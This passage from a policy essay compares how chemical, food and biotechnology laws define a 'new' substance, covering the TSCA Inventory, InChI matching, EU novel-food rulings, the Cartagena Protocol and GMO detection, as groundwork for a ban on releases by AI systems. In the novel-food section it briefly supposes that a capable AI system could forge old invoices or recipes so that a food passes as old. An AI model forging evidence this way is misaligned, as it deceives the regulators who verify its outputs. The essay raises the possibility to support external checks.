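Carbon nanotubes are a different case because their atoms are bonded in a different arrangement from those in diamond or ordinary graphite. In October 2008, EPA warned companies in *Toxic Substances Control Act Inventory Status of Carbon Nanotubes* that TSCA requirements could apply to nanotubes. Companies still submit new-chemical notices for them, including Cabot's three filings from January 2026.

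According to analytica-world's *Are nanoscale materials new or existing chemical substances*, the scientist Andrew Maynard objected to EPA's approach, arguing that nanostructures with the same molecular identity can present different hazards. J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official, wanted the agency to use its powers over new uses of existing chemicals instead. Their objection is a strong argument about safety, but EPA was interpreting a statute that defines a substance by its molecules.

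The EU treats a chemical's nanoforms and its larger particles as the same substance. A nanoform is a form of a substance in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. Since January 2020, however, a company registering a substance under REACH has had to describe the nanoforms it makes and provide safety information that covers them.

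Drafters of a release ban could also include particle size in S. The verifier would then need to measure particles, and the ban would need cut-offs. For example, if 49 per cent of a powder's particles were in the nanometre range, a small change in milling could push it past the European threshold.

### How software compares two structures

For substances with a definite structure, chemists already have a rule that a computer can use to check whether two are the same. Free software converts a description of a molecule into a string of characters called the International Chemical Identifier, or InChI, and two structures match if their strings are identical. *InChI version 1.06* (Goodman, Pletnev and colleagues, 2021) explains that the identifier is meant to be canonical, which means that each molecule has exactly one string and each string belongs to exactly one molecule.

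The main difficulty is that people can describe the same molecule in many ways. A file lists its atoms and bonds in some order, and a molecule with N atoms other than hydrogen has about N! possible orders. For 2-methylpyridine, which has seven such atoms, that makes 5,040. The software applies fixed rules to renumber the atoms so that every order leads to the same result, and then writes the string in layers:

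InChI=1S/C6H7N/c1-6-4-2-3-5-7-6/h2-5H,1H3

The first layer after the version label is the formula, with six carbon atoms, seven hydrogens and one nitrogen. The "c" layer gives the connections. Atom 1 is joined to atom 6, atom 6 to atom 4, and so on round a ring that closes at atom 6. The "h" layer places the hydrogens, one on each of atoms 2 to 5 and three on atom 1. Some molecules need further layers for electric charge or stereochemistry. The string leaves out the positions of the double bonds, which chemists can draw in two equally correct ways for this molecule.

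Goodman and colleagues tested the software on the 111,476,790 molecules then in PubChem, a public database. They shuffled the atom order of each molecule 16 times and found 547 molecules for which the string could change, or about one in 200,000. Upgrading from version 1.05 to 1.06 changed the strings of another 6,524. Both rates are very low, but a release ban would have to specify the software version as well as the list, because an update could make an existing molecule look new.

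The software still needs a rule for what counts as one molecule, and chemists do not always agree on this. Tautomers are forms that convert into each other when a hydrogen atom moves. Standard InChI gives the tautomers acetamide and acetimidic acid the same string, according to *International chemical identifier for reactions (RInChI)*. This is often reasonable, because tautomers in the same bottle may be impossible to separate. But the standard is inconsistent. *InChI*, an article about it, describes a pyridine derivative that receives two different strings depending on which tautomer the chemist draws.

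Stereochemistry can lead to two different substances sharing a string, or to one substance having two. Version 1.05 gave the left- and right-handed forms of one ring compound, 1,7-dioxaspiro[5.5]undecane, the same string, while version 1.06 can give them different ones. Neither version covers atropisomers, which are stereoisomers that exist because part of the molecule cannot rotate freely. If a chemist leaves the stereochemistry undefined, the resulting string does not match the string for either specific form. The software cannot distinguish an equal blend of the two forms from a sample whose form the chemist did not know.

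The table compares ECHA's rules with what standard InChI would give for some of the cases above.

| Pair | ECHA's rules | Standard InChI |
|---|---|---|
| Copper sulphate, dry and with crystal water | Same | Different |
| Sodium benzoate and potassium benzoate | Different | Different |
| Left- and right-handed 2-chloropropan-1-ol | Different | Different |
| Products typically 81 and 99 per cent o-xylene | Same | Same, if the program compares only the main constituent |
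| Diglycerides from sunflower oil and from soya oil | Different | No single structure to compare |

Whether a mismatch is an error depends on the purpose. *ActivityFinder*, a tool for drug research, merges records that differ only in an added hydrochloride, because the active compound is the same. ECHA would treat them as separate substances. For a release ban, dividing substances too finely would usually be safer than grouping them too broadly, and the drafters could then add exceptions for harmless differences such as water held in the crystal.

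### Errors in the records

Even a perfect algorithm gives the wrong answer if the list links a chemical to the wrong structure. *EPA's DSSTox database* (Grulke, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how EPA researchers had this problem when they expanded DSSTox, which connects chemicals to toxicity data. They accepted a record only if its CAS number, name and structure matched one another uniquely. The share of conflicting records ranged from 12 per cent within EPA's own substance registry to 49 per cent across two public databases, ChemID and PubChem.

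Many of the errors came from confusing a compound with one of its salts or stereoisomers. Others came from CAS numbers that the Chemical Abstracts Service had withdrawn and replaced but that still circulated online. Each CAS number ends in a check digit, which helps programs catch typing errors, but a number can pass the check and still belong to a different chemical. Grulke and colleagues regard the service's own database, which requires a commercial licence, as the only definitive source. An independent auditor of a release ban might have to pay to find out what some of the entries mean.

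Akhondi, Kors and Muresan (2012), in *Consistency of systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases*, checked whether the names and codes in five databases of drugs and other small molecules matched the structures stored with them. Agreement ranged from 37.2 to 98.5 per cent, depending on the database and the type of identifier. When they ignored stereochemistry, it rose to between 84.8 and 99.9 per cent.

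They also followed links from one database to another. The linked structures agreed in 25.8 to 93.7 per cent of cases, although the lowest figure came from a database that often linked one compound to several PubChem records. These results are old, and the databases hold mainly drugs and metabolites, so the rates may not apply to industrial chemicals today. The results still suggest that bad records are a much bigger risk than bad algorithms. Ignoring stereochemistry would remove most of the conflicts, but a ban that ignored it would treat new stereoisomers as existing substances and allow them.

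Records for UVCBs have more serious problems. Lai and colleagues found entries in ECHA's database that gave the name as "the substance is UVCB" or something equally uninformative. They also cite a review of 155 registration dossiers for UVCBs, which found that an average of 49 per cent used test material that did not match the substance the company was registering. If companies cannot reliably match a UVCB to their own test sample, a program that has only the name will not identify it reliably either.

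### How much of a list a program could compare

InChI requires a chemical structure, and most UVCBs have none on record. From a name such as "Distillates, petroleum, steam-cracked", a chemist can learn how a refinery made the material but not which molecules it contains. Polymers are a partial exception, because newer versions of InChI can encode them by their monomers or repeating units. This feature was still experimental in version 1.06 and was not part of standard InChI.

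Researchers have proposed ways to extend machine-readable identifiers to complex substances. The most developed is Mixture InChI, which records the identity of each constituent, its quantity and how the constituents are grouped. It works well for a solution of known compounds. For a plant extract or a tar, somebody would first have to identify the constituents. Lai and colleagues note that the analytical methods differ between types of UVCB and that reference samples are scarce.

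The best available figures for the share of substances with a structure that can be compared cover chemical registers in general, not the TSCA Inventory alone. Lai and colleagues put UVCBs at 20 to 40 per cent of the chemicals registered in the EU and the United States. They also cite a global inventory in which more than 70,000 of over 235,000 chemicals with CAS numbers, or about 30 per cent, are UVCBs or polymers. The other 70 per cent or so might have a definite structure. An earlier EPA survey, *The Toxicity Data Landscape for Environmental Chemicals*, had structures for 7,099 of 9,912 chemicals, or 72 per cent.

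A program could therefore probably compare about seven entries in ten by structure, if the records were correct and the confidential identities were available. The share by weight would probably be much lower, because refineries make UVCBs in enormous quantities. Companies made or imported 1,027 million tonnes of petroleum substances in the EU in 2018. An AI system that designs individual drug-like molecules would mostly produce structures that InChI can represent. If the system ran a refinery or a fermentation plant, the verifier would need trustworthy records from the plant to check the raw materials and process against the listed description.

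## New as lacking a history of use: EU novel-food law

A food is novel in the EU if too few people there ate it before a fixed date in 1997. European food law has no inventory of existing foods, and a food's structure doesn't show how many people ate it, so someone has to find out what Europeans were eating before that date.

Article 3 of the Novel Food Regulation (consolidated on EUR-Lex as *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015)) defines a food as novel if people did not consume it "to a significant degree" within the Union before 15 May 1997 and it belongs to at least one of ten categories. The first novel-food law took effect on that day, and legislators kept that date in 2015 for continuity, according to the recitals. Consumption in countries that joined the EU later also counts, so a food that was common in Poland in 1990 is not novel.

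The Regulation does not cover genetically modified foods, which have their own law. It also excludes additives, flavourings, enzymes and extraction solvents, but only when companies use them for those purposes.

### The ten categories

| Category | What it turns on |
|---|---|
| New or intentionally modified molecular structure, not present in EU food before the cut-off | Structure |
| Food from microorganisms, fungi or algae | Source |
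| Food from minerals | Source |
| Food from plants, with exceptions for familiar species | Source, then history and method of propagation |
| Food from animals, with an exception for traditional breeding | Source, then history and method of breeding |
| Food from cell or tissue cultures | Source and process |
| Food from a production process new since the cut-off, if the process changes the food significantly | Process |
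| Engineered nanomaterials | Structure, mainly particle size |
| Vitamins, minerals and similar substances made by a new process or containing nanomaterials | Process or structure |
| Food that was sold only in supplements before the cut-off, now meant for other foods | Use |

Together, the source categories cover almost everything people eat. Without the exceptions for plants and animals, every apple variety bred since 1997 could need an authorisation. A plant food falls outside its category if it has a history of safe use in the EU and growers propagate the plant by traditional methods. Newer methods also qualify if they do not significantly change the food's composition in ways that affect nutrition, metabolism or the level of undesirable substances.

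The process category has the same condition. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2015/2283*, a summary of the law, gives the example of bread treated with ultraviolet light to increase its vitamin D content. Europeans have long eaten bread, but this treatment changes its nutritional value, so the treated bread counts as a different food. A new oven that baked the same bread faster would not change its nutritional value. In the schema, this condition is part of the identity rule S, and applying it takes knowledge of nutrition and toxicology. ECHA's rules for enzymes and minerals have the same problem.

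The last category adds a condition about use. If Europeans took a plant extract only in capsules before 1997, a company that puts it in breakfast cereal is selling a novel food. This makes sense for safety, since people may consume far more of the extract in cereal than in capsules. But a verifier would need to know what product the extract was going into.

### How companies establish a food's status

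Suppose a company wants to sell flour made from the seeds of a wild plant. The Finnish Food Authority warns in *Novel foods and processes* that wild plants can be novel foods, even if they have grown in Europe for thousands of years. The company must check the flour's status and make the first judgement itself, as it would under the "generally recognized as safe" route in the United States. If it is unsure, it must consult the member state where it first intends to sell the flour and supply the information officials need. That state may ask the other member states and the European Commission for their views. The Commission can also make a binding decision on a particular food's status.

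The company can look for earlier findings in the Novel Food Catalogue, which is not legally binding. FoodChain ID, a consultancy, describes the catalogue as a record of what member states know about certain ingredients. The consultancy advises companies to prove past consumption with documents such as sales statistics, invoices, import papers, dated labels and kitchen recipes. A price list is not enough by itself because it does not show that anyone sold the product in the EU before 1997.

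If the flour is novel, the company needs an authorisation. The Commission normally asks the European Food Safety Authority for an opinion, which is due within nine months of a valid application. The Commission then has seven months to put a draft decision to a committee of member states. Both periods can be extended. Once authorised, the food goes on the Union list, and only novel foods on that list may be sold.

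An authorised food is still novel in law, whereas a chemical stops being new once EPA adds it to the TSCA Inventory. The baseline stays fixed in 1997, and authorised foods are added to a separate list of exceptions. Each entry includes a specification for the food and, where needed, the permitted uses, maximum amounts and warnings for particular groups. A program could check a product against these terms instead of assuming that a listed food is permitted for any use.

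It would also have to check who was selling the food. When an authorisation depends on a company's own unpublished studies, that company can get the exclusive right to sell the food for five years, unless a competitor gets authorisation without using those studies or with the company's agreement. The Commission can also remove foods from the list, so a product that passes today may fail later.

Foods with a long history of use outside the EU have a lighter procedure. The applicant needs data on the food's composition and evidence that many people in at least one non-EU country have eaten it as part of their usual diet for at least 25 years. The food must come from primary production, such as farming, fishing or gathering. Foods made by new processes that change them significantly do not qualify, nor do foods with a new molecular structure. Member states and the Authority have four months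 to raise reasoned safety objections. If nobody objects, the Commission must authorise the food. If there is an objection, the food cannot be authorised through this procedure, and the applicant has to answer the objection in a fuller application.

Use outside the EU counts up to the day of the notification, while use inside the EU counts only if it came before the 1997 cut-off. A food that became popular in Peru in 2000 could therefore qualify now, but one that became popular in France that year still fails the 1997 condition, however many people have eaten it since.

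### Four disputes over the wording

Three of the four cases below concerned the 1997 law, which had the same cut-off but fewer categories.

In *M-K Europa GmbH & Co. KG v Stadt Regensburg* (2009), the European Court of Justice considered Man-Koso, a health product that M-K Europa wanted to sell in Germany. Just Food, a trade publication, reported that it contained more than 50 fermented plant ingredients, including algae, burdock root and lotus root. A Bavarian court asked whether the product fell outside the novel-food law because its individual ingredients had a history of safe use. The Court of Justice held that this history was not enough, and neither was a safety record from outside Europe. The 2015 law relaxed that last rule by creating the 25-year route.

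TSCA, by contrast, does not treat a blend of listed chemicals as new if they do not react. Chemistry partly explains the difference, because fermentation changes the ingredients. The ruling means that checking a list of ingredients is not enough to show that a food is old, but it does not make every new recipe novel.

The second case, Davitas, concerned clinoptilolite, a mineral formed from volcanic ash millions of years ago. Davitas sold it as a powder for "detox". Bavarian authorities banned the product in 2013, and the company challenged the ban. According to *Is Clinoptilolite classed as a 'novel food'?*, an analysis by the law firm Gowling WLG, the company accepted that Europeans had not eaten significant amounts of the mineral before 1997. The dispute was about the law's categories, which did not then include one for minerals. The authorities relied on the category for foods with a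 "new primary molecular structure".

Davitas replied that the structure was ancient and that milling had not changed it. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-448/14, Davitas*, the company also argued that the law was a response to genetic modification and that the mineral was already used in animal feed. The Bavarian court asked whether a structure could count as new just because nobody had used it in human food, or whether it had to be absent from nature. In November 2016 the Court ruled that absence from human food was enough. Otherwise, a natural substance that nobody had eaten could reach the market without a safety assessment.

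Gowling WLG argues that this was wrong because, if "new structure" just means "not eaten before 1997", the second condition repeats the first and the categories add nothing. That is a good objection to how the text was read, but the result makes sense for safety. British advisers had rejected an application for the same mineral in 2008 because of inadequate safety data. The 2015 Regulation, already adopted when the Court ruled, avoids the dispute. It defines a new structure by reference to earlier use in food and adds a category for minerals.

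Four years later the Court took a much more literal approach. Entoma, a French company, sold whole mealworms, locusts and crickets as food. In January 2016 the Paris police authority ordered the company to withdraw them because it had no authorisation. The 1997 law covered "food ingredients isolated from animals", and France's highest administrative court asked whether that included whole animals. In *Entoma SAS v Ministre de l'Économie et des Finances* (2020), the European Court of Justice held that it did not, because an ingredient is normally part of a larger food and a whole insect has not been isolated from an animal.

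The French government had argued that a whole insect was as risky to eat as an ingredient taken from one. The Court accepted that treating them differently might look illogical on health grounds, but it refused to read the regulation more broadly than its clear wording allowed. It also suggested that legislators in 1997 had regulated only the products they expected to reach the market. Member states remained free to require their own safety checks. The commentary *An Enlightenment on the Scope of Regulation (EC) no 258/97* (2020) criticises the judgment as inconsistent with earlier rulings.

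The contrast with Davitas at least partly supports that criticism. The Court read one category broadly in Davitas to protect health, but read another narrowly in Entoma's case despite the same concern. The wording of the second category, "isolated from animals", was admittedly clearer. A program built from the 1997 text could not have reliably predicted both results. Entoma also waited more than four years for an answer about three common insects.

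The 2015 Regulation explicitly covers whole insects, which the old law had omitted, and provides a transition period for sellers whose products had been lawful under that law. CMS's *First insect product granted novel food approval in the EU* reports that the first EU-wide approval for an insect food went to mealworm. *Novel foods* (2009), a paper in the *British Journal of Nutrition*, had already described another gap, a "grey area" of recent foods that did not count as novel although nobody had established that they were safe. Drafters of a release ban could avoid such gaps by not using categories, but they would then need other exceptions for ordinary variation, such as new apples.

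The most recent of the four cases applied the 2015 law to flour from sprouted buckwheat. Producers sprouted the seeds in a solution containing spermidine, a compound found naturally in many foods, which gave the flour a high spermidine content. TLL The Longevity Labs sued Optimize Health Solutions in a court in Graz, Austria, which asked whether the flour was novel or fell under the exception for familiar plants.

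In *TLL The Longevity Labs* (2023), the European Court of Justice held that the flour was novel. The flour came from a plant, and sprouting the seeds in this way was not a method of plant propagation. There was also no sign that compositional data and at least 25 years of use in an EU country had confirmed its safety. The Regulation gives the 25-year figure only for foods from outside the EU. The Court therefore used it to set a minimum length for a "history of safe food use" inside the EU, which the legislators had left undefined. Jukes reproduces the ruling in *European Court of Justice*, a collection of food-law cases.

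### A baseline without a complete record

With an inventory, a company can fail to report a chemical, but everyone can agree afterwards on whether it is on the list. The baseline in food law is what millions of people ate, and no one recorded all of it. Shops kept some invoices, but a family that gathered seeds every autumn probably kept no records.

In practice, the baseline consists of the foods whose earlier use someone can document. If a company cannot find evidence that an old regional food was used earlier, officials are likely to treat it as novel. The closed-world assumption for inventories likewise treats old items as new when they are missing from the records. The documented baseline may also shrink as businesses close and discard papers from the 1990s. The catalogue limits this loss by preserving officials' past findings.

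"Significant degree" makes the problem harder because the Regulation gives no number. If records showed that 30,000 people in one region ate the seed flour every winter, officials could reasonably disagree about whether it matters more that this is a large share of the region's population or a tiny share of the Union's. A threshold such as 100 tonnes a year would remove the vagueness, but someone would still have to establish how much people ate in 1996. In *HLH Warenvertriebs Orthica v Deutschland* (2005), the European Court of Justice confirmed that the extent of consumption must be judged as of the cut-off date. National judges may use an opinion from the Food Safety Authority as evidence, but they cannot refer the question to it.

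Many products of an AI system would be easy to classify under this test. Nobody has eaten a protein that a computer designed last week, so a verifier could reject it without knowing whether it was toxic. Obscure old foods are harder to classify, and a verifier that demanded documents would make most of its mistakes by blocking them. But a capable AI system could forge an invoice or a recipe from 1995, so the drafters would need people outside the system to authenticate the evidence before a food joined the baseline.

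### What long use can show about safety

A long history of people eating a food is some evidence that it is safe, and using that evidence doesn't require extrapolating from rats or a computer model. People also tend to stop eating things that quickly make them ill, which removes some of the most harmful foods from a traditional diet.

A food's history of use can put a rough upper limit on its risk of causing a severe reaction. If each person who eats the food has an independent probability p of such a reaction, the chance that n people all escape one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. So if 100,000 people have eaten the food and none has had a severe reaction, the risk is probably below 3 in 100,000. This result depends on people recognising a reaction and linking it to the food.

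That assumption fails for slow harms. If 5 per cent of people develop a certain disease anyway, and the food raises the figure to 5.5 per cent, there would be 5,500 cases among 100,000 eaters instead of 5,000. A good study could detect the difference, because chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 140. But if everyone in a community eats the food, there is nobody to compare them with, and doctors would see only a common disease. The 25-year minimum is also too short to reveal a cancer that takes 30 years to develop. These limits are a reason to require compositional data and scientific review as well as a history of use, as the Regulation does.

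The evidence also applies only to the way people used the food in the past. Cassava contains compounds that release cyanide, and communities that depend on it make it safe by soaking, drying or cooking it. A factory that used cassava without this preparation could not rely on their experience. Dose matters too. In the buckwheat case, buckwheat and spermidine were both familiar, but the concentration of spermidine in the flour was not. A food with a safe record in one population may also be unsafe for another. Mealworm, for example, can cause reactions in people who are allergic to shellfish, and CMS notes that the EU approval came with allergen labelling.

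## New as made by modern biotechnology: the Cartagena Protocol and related rules

Only some of the ten categories in EU food law depend on how a food is made, but under the Cartagena Protocol the method always matters. The treaty has been in force since September 2003 and has more than 170 parties, including the EU but not the United States.

### The definition clause by clause

Article 3 of the Protocol builds the term "living modified organism" (LMO) from three conditions, all of which an organism must meet:

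LMO(x) ⇔ Living(x) and Novel(x) and Technique(x)

The Protocol defines a living organism as any biological entity "capable of transferring or replicating genetic material". It expressly includes sterile organisms, viruses and viroids, which are small loops of RNA that infect plants. A kernel of genetically modified maize counts as a living organism, but flour milled from it does not. Bare DNA probably does not count either, because it cannot copy itself without a cell or laboratory equipment. The Protocol would therefore not cover the output of Omohundro's synthesiser until somebody put it into a cell.

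The Protocol does not define "novel combination of genetic material", and it provides no list or cut-off date for judging novelty. A maize plant with a bacterial gene is a clear example. A plant that has lost three letters of its own DNA is much harder to classify, because the text supports more than one reading. On one reading, a combination requires at least two things that someone has joined, so a deletion cannot create one. On another, any new order of DNA letters is a new combination.

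In practice, novelty does not expire. Farmers have grown insect-resistant maize since 1996, but it is still an LMO.

The technique condition, which the Protocol calls "modern biotechnology", has several parts:

Technique(x) ⇔ (nucleic acid technique or distant cell fusion) and overcomes natural barriers and not traditional

The first option covers work on DNA or RNA outside a living organism ("in vitro"), including recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. It also covers injecting DNA or RNA directly into cells. The second covers the fusion of cells from organisms in different taxonomic families. Under either option, the technique must overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination and must not be one used in traditional breeding and selection.

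The clause about barriers is the hardest to apply to gene editing. In CRISPR, the most common form, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen place in the genome, where the enzyme cuts the DNA. The cell often loses a few letters of DNA when it repairs the cut. If the clause refers to what a technique can do, CRISPR meets it, because laboratories can use CRISPR to insert genes from unrelated species. If the clause refers to what the technique did in a particular organism, a small deletion may not meet it, because the same deletion could have happened by chance.

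An LMO must both have a novel combination of genes and be made with modern biotechnology. Breeders created triticale by crossing wheat with rye, which belong to different genera. The cereal has a combination of genes that no earlier crop had, but it is not an LMO because it came from traditional breeding. A laboratory could use recombinant DNA techniques to cut a gene out of a bacterium and put an identical copy back in the same place. That bacterium would not be an LMO either, because its combination of genes would not be new.

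### What the treaty requires of exporters and importers

An exporter who wants to ship an LMO for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, must follow the Protocol's advance informed agreement procedure. Before the first shipment, the exporting country must notify the importing country's authority in writing or require the exporter to do so. The notification describes the organism, the genetic change and the intended use, and includes a risk assessment.

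The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notification. Within 270 days of receiving it, the country must approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. A failure to respond does not count as consent. The country must base its decision on a scientific risk assessment, and it may require the exporter to carry out the assessment and pay for it. It may also refuse the import when the science is uncertain.

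The procedure does not apply to LMOs in transit, LMOs going into contained use (such as in a sealed laboratory), or grain for food, feed or processing. For such grain, a country that approves an LMO for domestic use must tell the other parties through a shared database within 15 days, and each may then apply its own import law. The same maize kernel can therefore fall under either procedure, depending on whether the buyer plans to plant or mill it.

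Article 13 allows an importing country to exempt chosen LMOs from the procedure altogether. Delegates were still gathering evidence on how this works more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. A negotiating text, CBD's *Non-paper on item 7* (2025), invites countries to report their experience with such simplified procedures. (The CBD is the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Protocol's parent treaty.)

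A release ban that copied this procedure would have a large gap, because the procedure applies only when an organism crosses a border. A company that releases an LMO in its own country needs no foreign consent, although national law may require a permit.

### Europe's exempt techniques

The EU's own rules cover domestic releases as well as imports. Under Directive 2001/18, anyone who wants to release a genetically modified organism (GMO) must first get authorisation, which depends on an environmental risk assessment. The Directive defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination. Its annexes list which techniques create GMOs, which do not, and which create GMOs but are exempt.

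The Directive exempts mutagenesis, provided that the breeder uses no recombinant DNA or RNA. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, and then kept the useful plants. Gene editing also causes mutations, and it can often be done without leaving recombinant DNA in the plant. The Directive does not specify whether "mutagenesis" means only the methods that breeders were using in 2001.

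French farming and environmental groups, led by the union Confédération paysanne, took this question to court. In *Confédération paysanne and Others* (C-528/16, July 2018), the European Court of Justice held that all organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that the exemption covers only techniques with a long safety record that breeders have conventionally used in many applications. Gene-edited organisms therefore need authorisation. Michal Bobek, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had thought the exemption covered every mutagenesis technique that met the condition about recombinant material.

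The Court relied on a recital in the Directive that gives this reason for the exemption. It also noted that newer techniques can produce modified varieties much faster and in much greater numbers than random mutagenesis. That point would apply even more strongly to an AI system that designs thousands of variants a day.

After this ruling, the exemption works like grandfathering, except that its baseline consists of methods instead of substances. Courts therefore need a rule for deciding whether two methods are the same, which the European Court of Justice supplied five years later. Some breeders apply radiation or chemicals to plant cells in a dish instead of to whole seeds or plants. France's highest administrative court had held in 2020 that this was a newer method outside the exemption, and then asked the European Court of Justice how to tell one method from another.

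In its second *Confédération paysanne* ruling (C-688/21, February 2023), the Court held that a variant of an established method is exempt if it uses the same kind of mutagenic agent and its other features are unlikely to produce genetic changes that differ in nature or rate from those the established method produces. Growing cells in a dish does not by itself take a method outside the exemption.

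This is a sensible rule for judges, but a program could not apply it from the method's name alone, because someone would have to know which mutations each method causes and how often. In 2026 the EU adopted numerical criteria that will exempt many edited plants from the ordinary GMO rules, but the criteria do not cover animals or microorganisms.

### The American test of different genera

EPA regulates some microorganisms under TSCA as though they were chemicals. Its 1997 regulations treat a microorganism as new if it is "intergeneric", which means that someone deliberately combined genetic material from organisms in different genera (the taxonomic rank above species). EPA regards every other microorganism as automatically on the TSCA Inventory, so it doesn't have to list the world's bacteria, most of which nobody has described.

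Commercial production or import of a new microorganism requires the same 90-day notice as a new chemical, but field trials have a separate application with a 60-day review. One exception covers microorganisms whose only material from another genus is a well-characterised stretch of DNA that regulates genes but does not encode anything. TSCA's general exclusions also apply, so the test does not cover a bacterium made only for food.

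EPA reasoned that organisms in different genera are less likely to exchange genes in nature, so combining their genes is more likely to produce unfamiliar traits. But whether genes come from different genera is a crude measure of danger. A company could move a toxin gene from *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which causes serious hospital infections, into *Pseudomonas putida*, a soil bacterium in the same genus, without creating a new microorganism under TSCA. Adding a harmless colour gene from a jellyfish to *P. putida* would create a new one.

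### The same organisms under three definitions

The table applies the three definitions to some hard cases. It leaves out the EU's numerical criteria of 2026. TSCA's test does not cover plants, so for the first three cases the last column gives the result for the same change in a microorganism.

| Case | Cartagena Protocol | Directive 2001/18 | TSCA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small deletion made by gene editing | Disputed | GMO | Not new |
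| Inserted gene bred out again, leaving no other change | Probably not an LMO | Unsettled | Probably not new |
| Gene moved by recombinant DNA between species of one genus | Usually an LMO | GMO | Not new |
| Synthetic genome, exact copy of a natural one | Probably not an LMO | Unsettled | Not new |
| Synthetic genome, heavily redesigned | LMO | GMO | Probably new |
| Gene moved from *Lactobacillus plantarum* to *Lactobacillus acidophilus* | LMO | GMO | Not new until 2020, apparently new since |

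The second case is common in plant breeding. A breeder may insert a gene to speed up flowering, then select offspring that did not inherit it. Under the Protocol, an LMO must "possess" a novel combination, and these offspring do not. Their status in the EU is less certain because the Directive's exemptions exclude methods that involve other GMOs. Breeders often use the same method to remove the gene for the CRISPR enzyme after the enzyme has made its cut. The edit remains in the plant, so the plant's status is the same as in the first row.

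Whether the Protocol covers an organism with a gene from another species in its genus can depend on whether the two species interbreed. Scientists have moved a gene for blight resistance from a wild Mexican potato into the cultivated potato. The two species cannot easily cross, so the transfer overcame a natural barrier. If they crossed freely, the exporter could argue that there was no barrier to overcome.

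A synthetic genome can take a great deal of biotechnology to make without being new, as when chemists copy a natural bacterial genome letter for letter. In 2019, by contrast, researchers in Cambridge built Syn61, a version of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* with a redesigned genome of four million letters. They replaced more than 18,000 codons, the three-letter units that encode the building blocks of proteins, with others that encode the same building blocks. The bacterium makes essentially the same proteins as before, but its DNA differs from anything in nature.

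The TSCA test is hard to apply to such DNA, because a sequence written on a computer does not come from any genus. Under a 1986 policy, EPA treats a synthetic gene as coming from the recipient's genus if it is the same or substantially the same as a gene known in that genus. Otherwise, EPA treats the organism as intergeneric. Whether Syn61's genes are "substantially the same" as known ones is open to argument. For a program to apply the policy, a drafter would need a similarity threshold and a database of known sequences for each genus, and an organism's classification could change whenever someone sequenced another wild strain.

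The last row depends on taxonomy alone. In April 2020, Zheng, Wittouck and colleagues divided the genus *Lactobacillus*, which then had 261 species, into 25 genera in *A taxonomic note on the genus Lactobacillus*. *L. acidophilus* kept its name, but *L. plantarum* became *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*. If a company had moved a gene from *L. plantarum* to *L. acidophilus* to make lactic acid for plastics, the result would have counted as an existing microorganism in 2019 and, on a plain reading, as a new one in 2021, even with the same DNA. EPA's definition of "intergeneric" does not specify which date's classification applies.

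The same paper merged two families of bacteria, which could also affect what the Protocol covers. Fusing cells from *Lactobacillus* and *Leuconostoc* counted as fusion beyond the taxonomic family before the merger, but no longer does. Drafters of a release ban could avoid these shifts by tying the ban to one published version of the classification, as they could with a fixed copy of the TSCA Inventory.

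### Why regulate the technique at all

A technique-based trigger can cover organisms its drafters did not foresee. Governments adopted the Protocol in 2000, before anyone had used CRISPR to edit a genome, but a plant given a foreign gene with CRISPR is plainly an LMO. The EU's 1997 novel-food law, by contrast, did not cover whole insects.

The trigger is also easy to state, and those who must comply can usually apply it themselves. A company knows whether it used recombinant DNA, even if it may not know what the resulting plant will do in a field. A ban on AI releases needs a trigger close to this one, since the aim is to avoid having to predict effects.

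The main objection is that organisms with identical DNA can have different legal status. A breeder who irradiates barley and finds a plant with a useful deletion can sell it in the EU without a GMO authorisation, but under the 2018 ruling a breeder who makes the same deletion with CRISPR needs one. The irradiated plant probably also carries many other mutations that nobody looked for. This distinction is very hard to defend if the purpose is to measure the risk of each plant.

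The Court's point about speed is the best reply. A technique that produces more variants, and can change parts of the genome that rarely change by chance, may deserve more scrutiny overall even if many of its products are ordinary. But this justifies monitoring a whole programme of work, and is little help in judging any single organism.

For a release ban, what a technique trigger misses is a bigger problem than the harmless things it catches. An AI-run laboratory could grow bacteria in rising doses of an antibiotic and keep the survivors. The resistant strain might be unlike anything found in nature, but it would be neither an LMO nor an intergeneric microorganism, because the laboratory used only selection. Exempting selection was reasonable when it was slow, but automation can speed it up. The drafters could extend the trigger to any organism that an AI system has deliberately changed,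 but they would then have to decide how much change counts.

### What laboratories can detect

An inspector enforcing a technique-based rule against someone who hides the technique needs evidence from the organism. Official laboratories can find most older GM crops because developers reused the same pieces of DNA. One common piece is a genetic switch from the cauliflower mosaic virus. Laboratories can screen grain shipments for it with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure.

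Edited plants may contain no such piece. The European Network of GMO Laboratories, which brings together the EU's official testing laboratories, concluded in *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by new mutagenesis techniques* (2019) that laboratories can validate a test for an edited plant only if they know the exact change and that change is unique to the plant. They have no general way to screen for unknown edits. Sequencing the whole genome doesn't solve this, because ordinary varieties of a crop differ in very many places and the laboratory cannot tell which differences came from editing.

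A rough calculation shows why a single changed letter is poor evidence. In thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often study, each DNA letter has about a seven in a billion chance of mutating per generation. Suppose wheat has the same rate. A hectare holds around 2.5 million wheat plants, each with two copies of any given letter, and a mutation can produce any of three other letters. The expected number of plants per hectare with one particular change is then

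2,500,000 × 2 × (7 × 10⁻⁹) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.012

or about one plant in every 86 hectares. A farmer would probably never notice it, but an exporter could truthfully say that the change occurs in nature.

A dispute over oilseed rape concerned this point. *A Real-Time Quantitative PCR Method Specific for Detection and Quantification of the First Commercialized Genome-Edited Plant* (Chhalliyil, Ilves and colleagues, 2020) described a test for a herbicide-tolerant variety from the American company Cibus. The test reliably detected the variety's single changed DNA letter. The European network replied that this showed the mutation was present, but not how it had arisen. Cibus had promoted the crop as gene-edited, but Canadian regulators had recorded that the mutation probably arose by chance while the cells were growing in culture.

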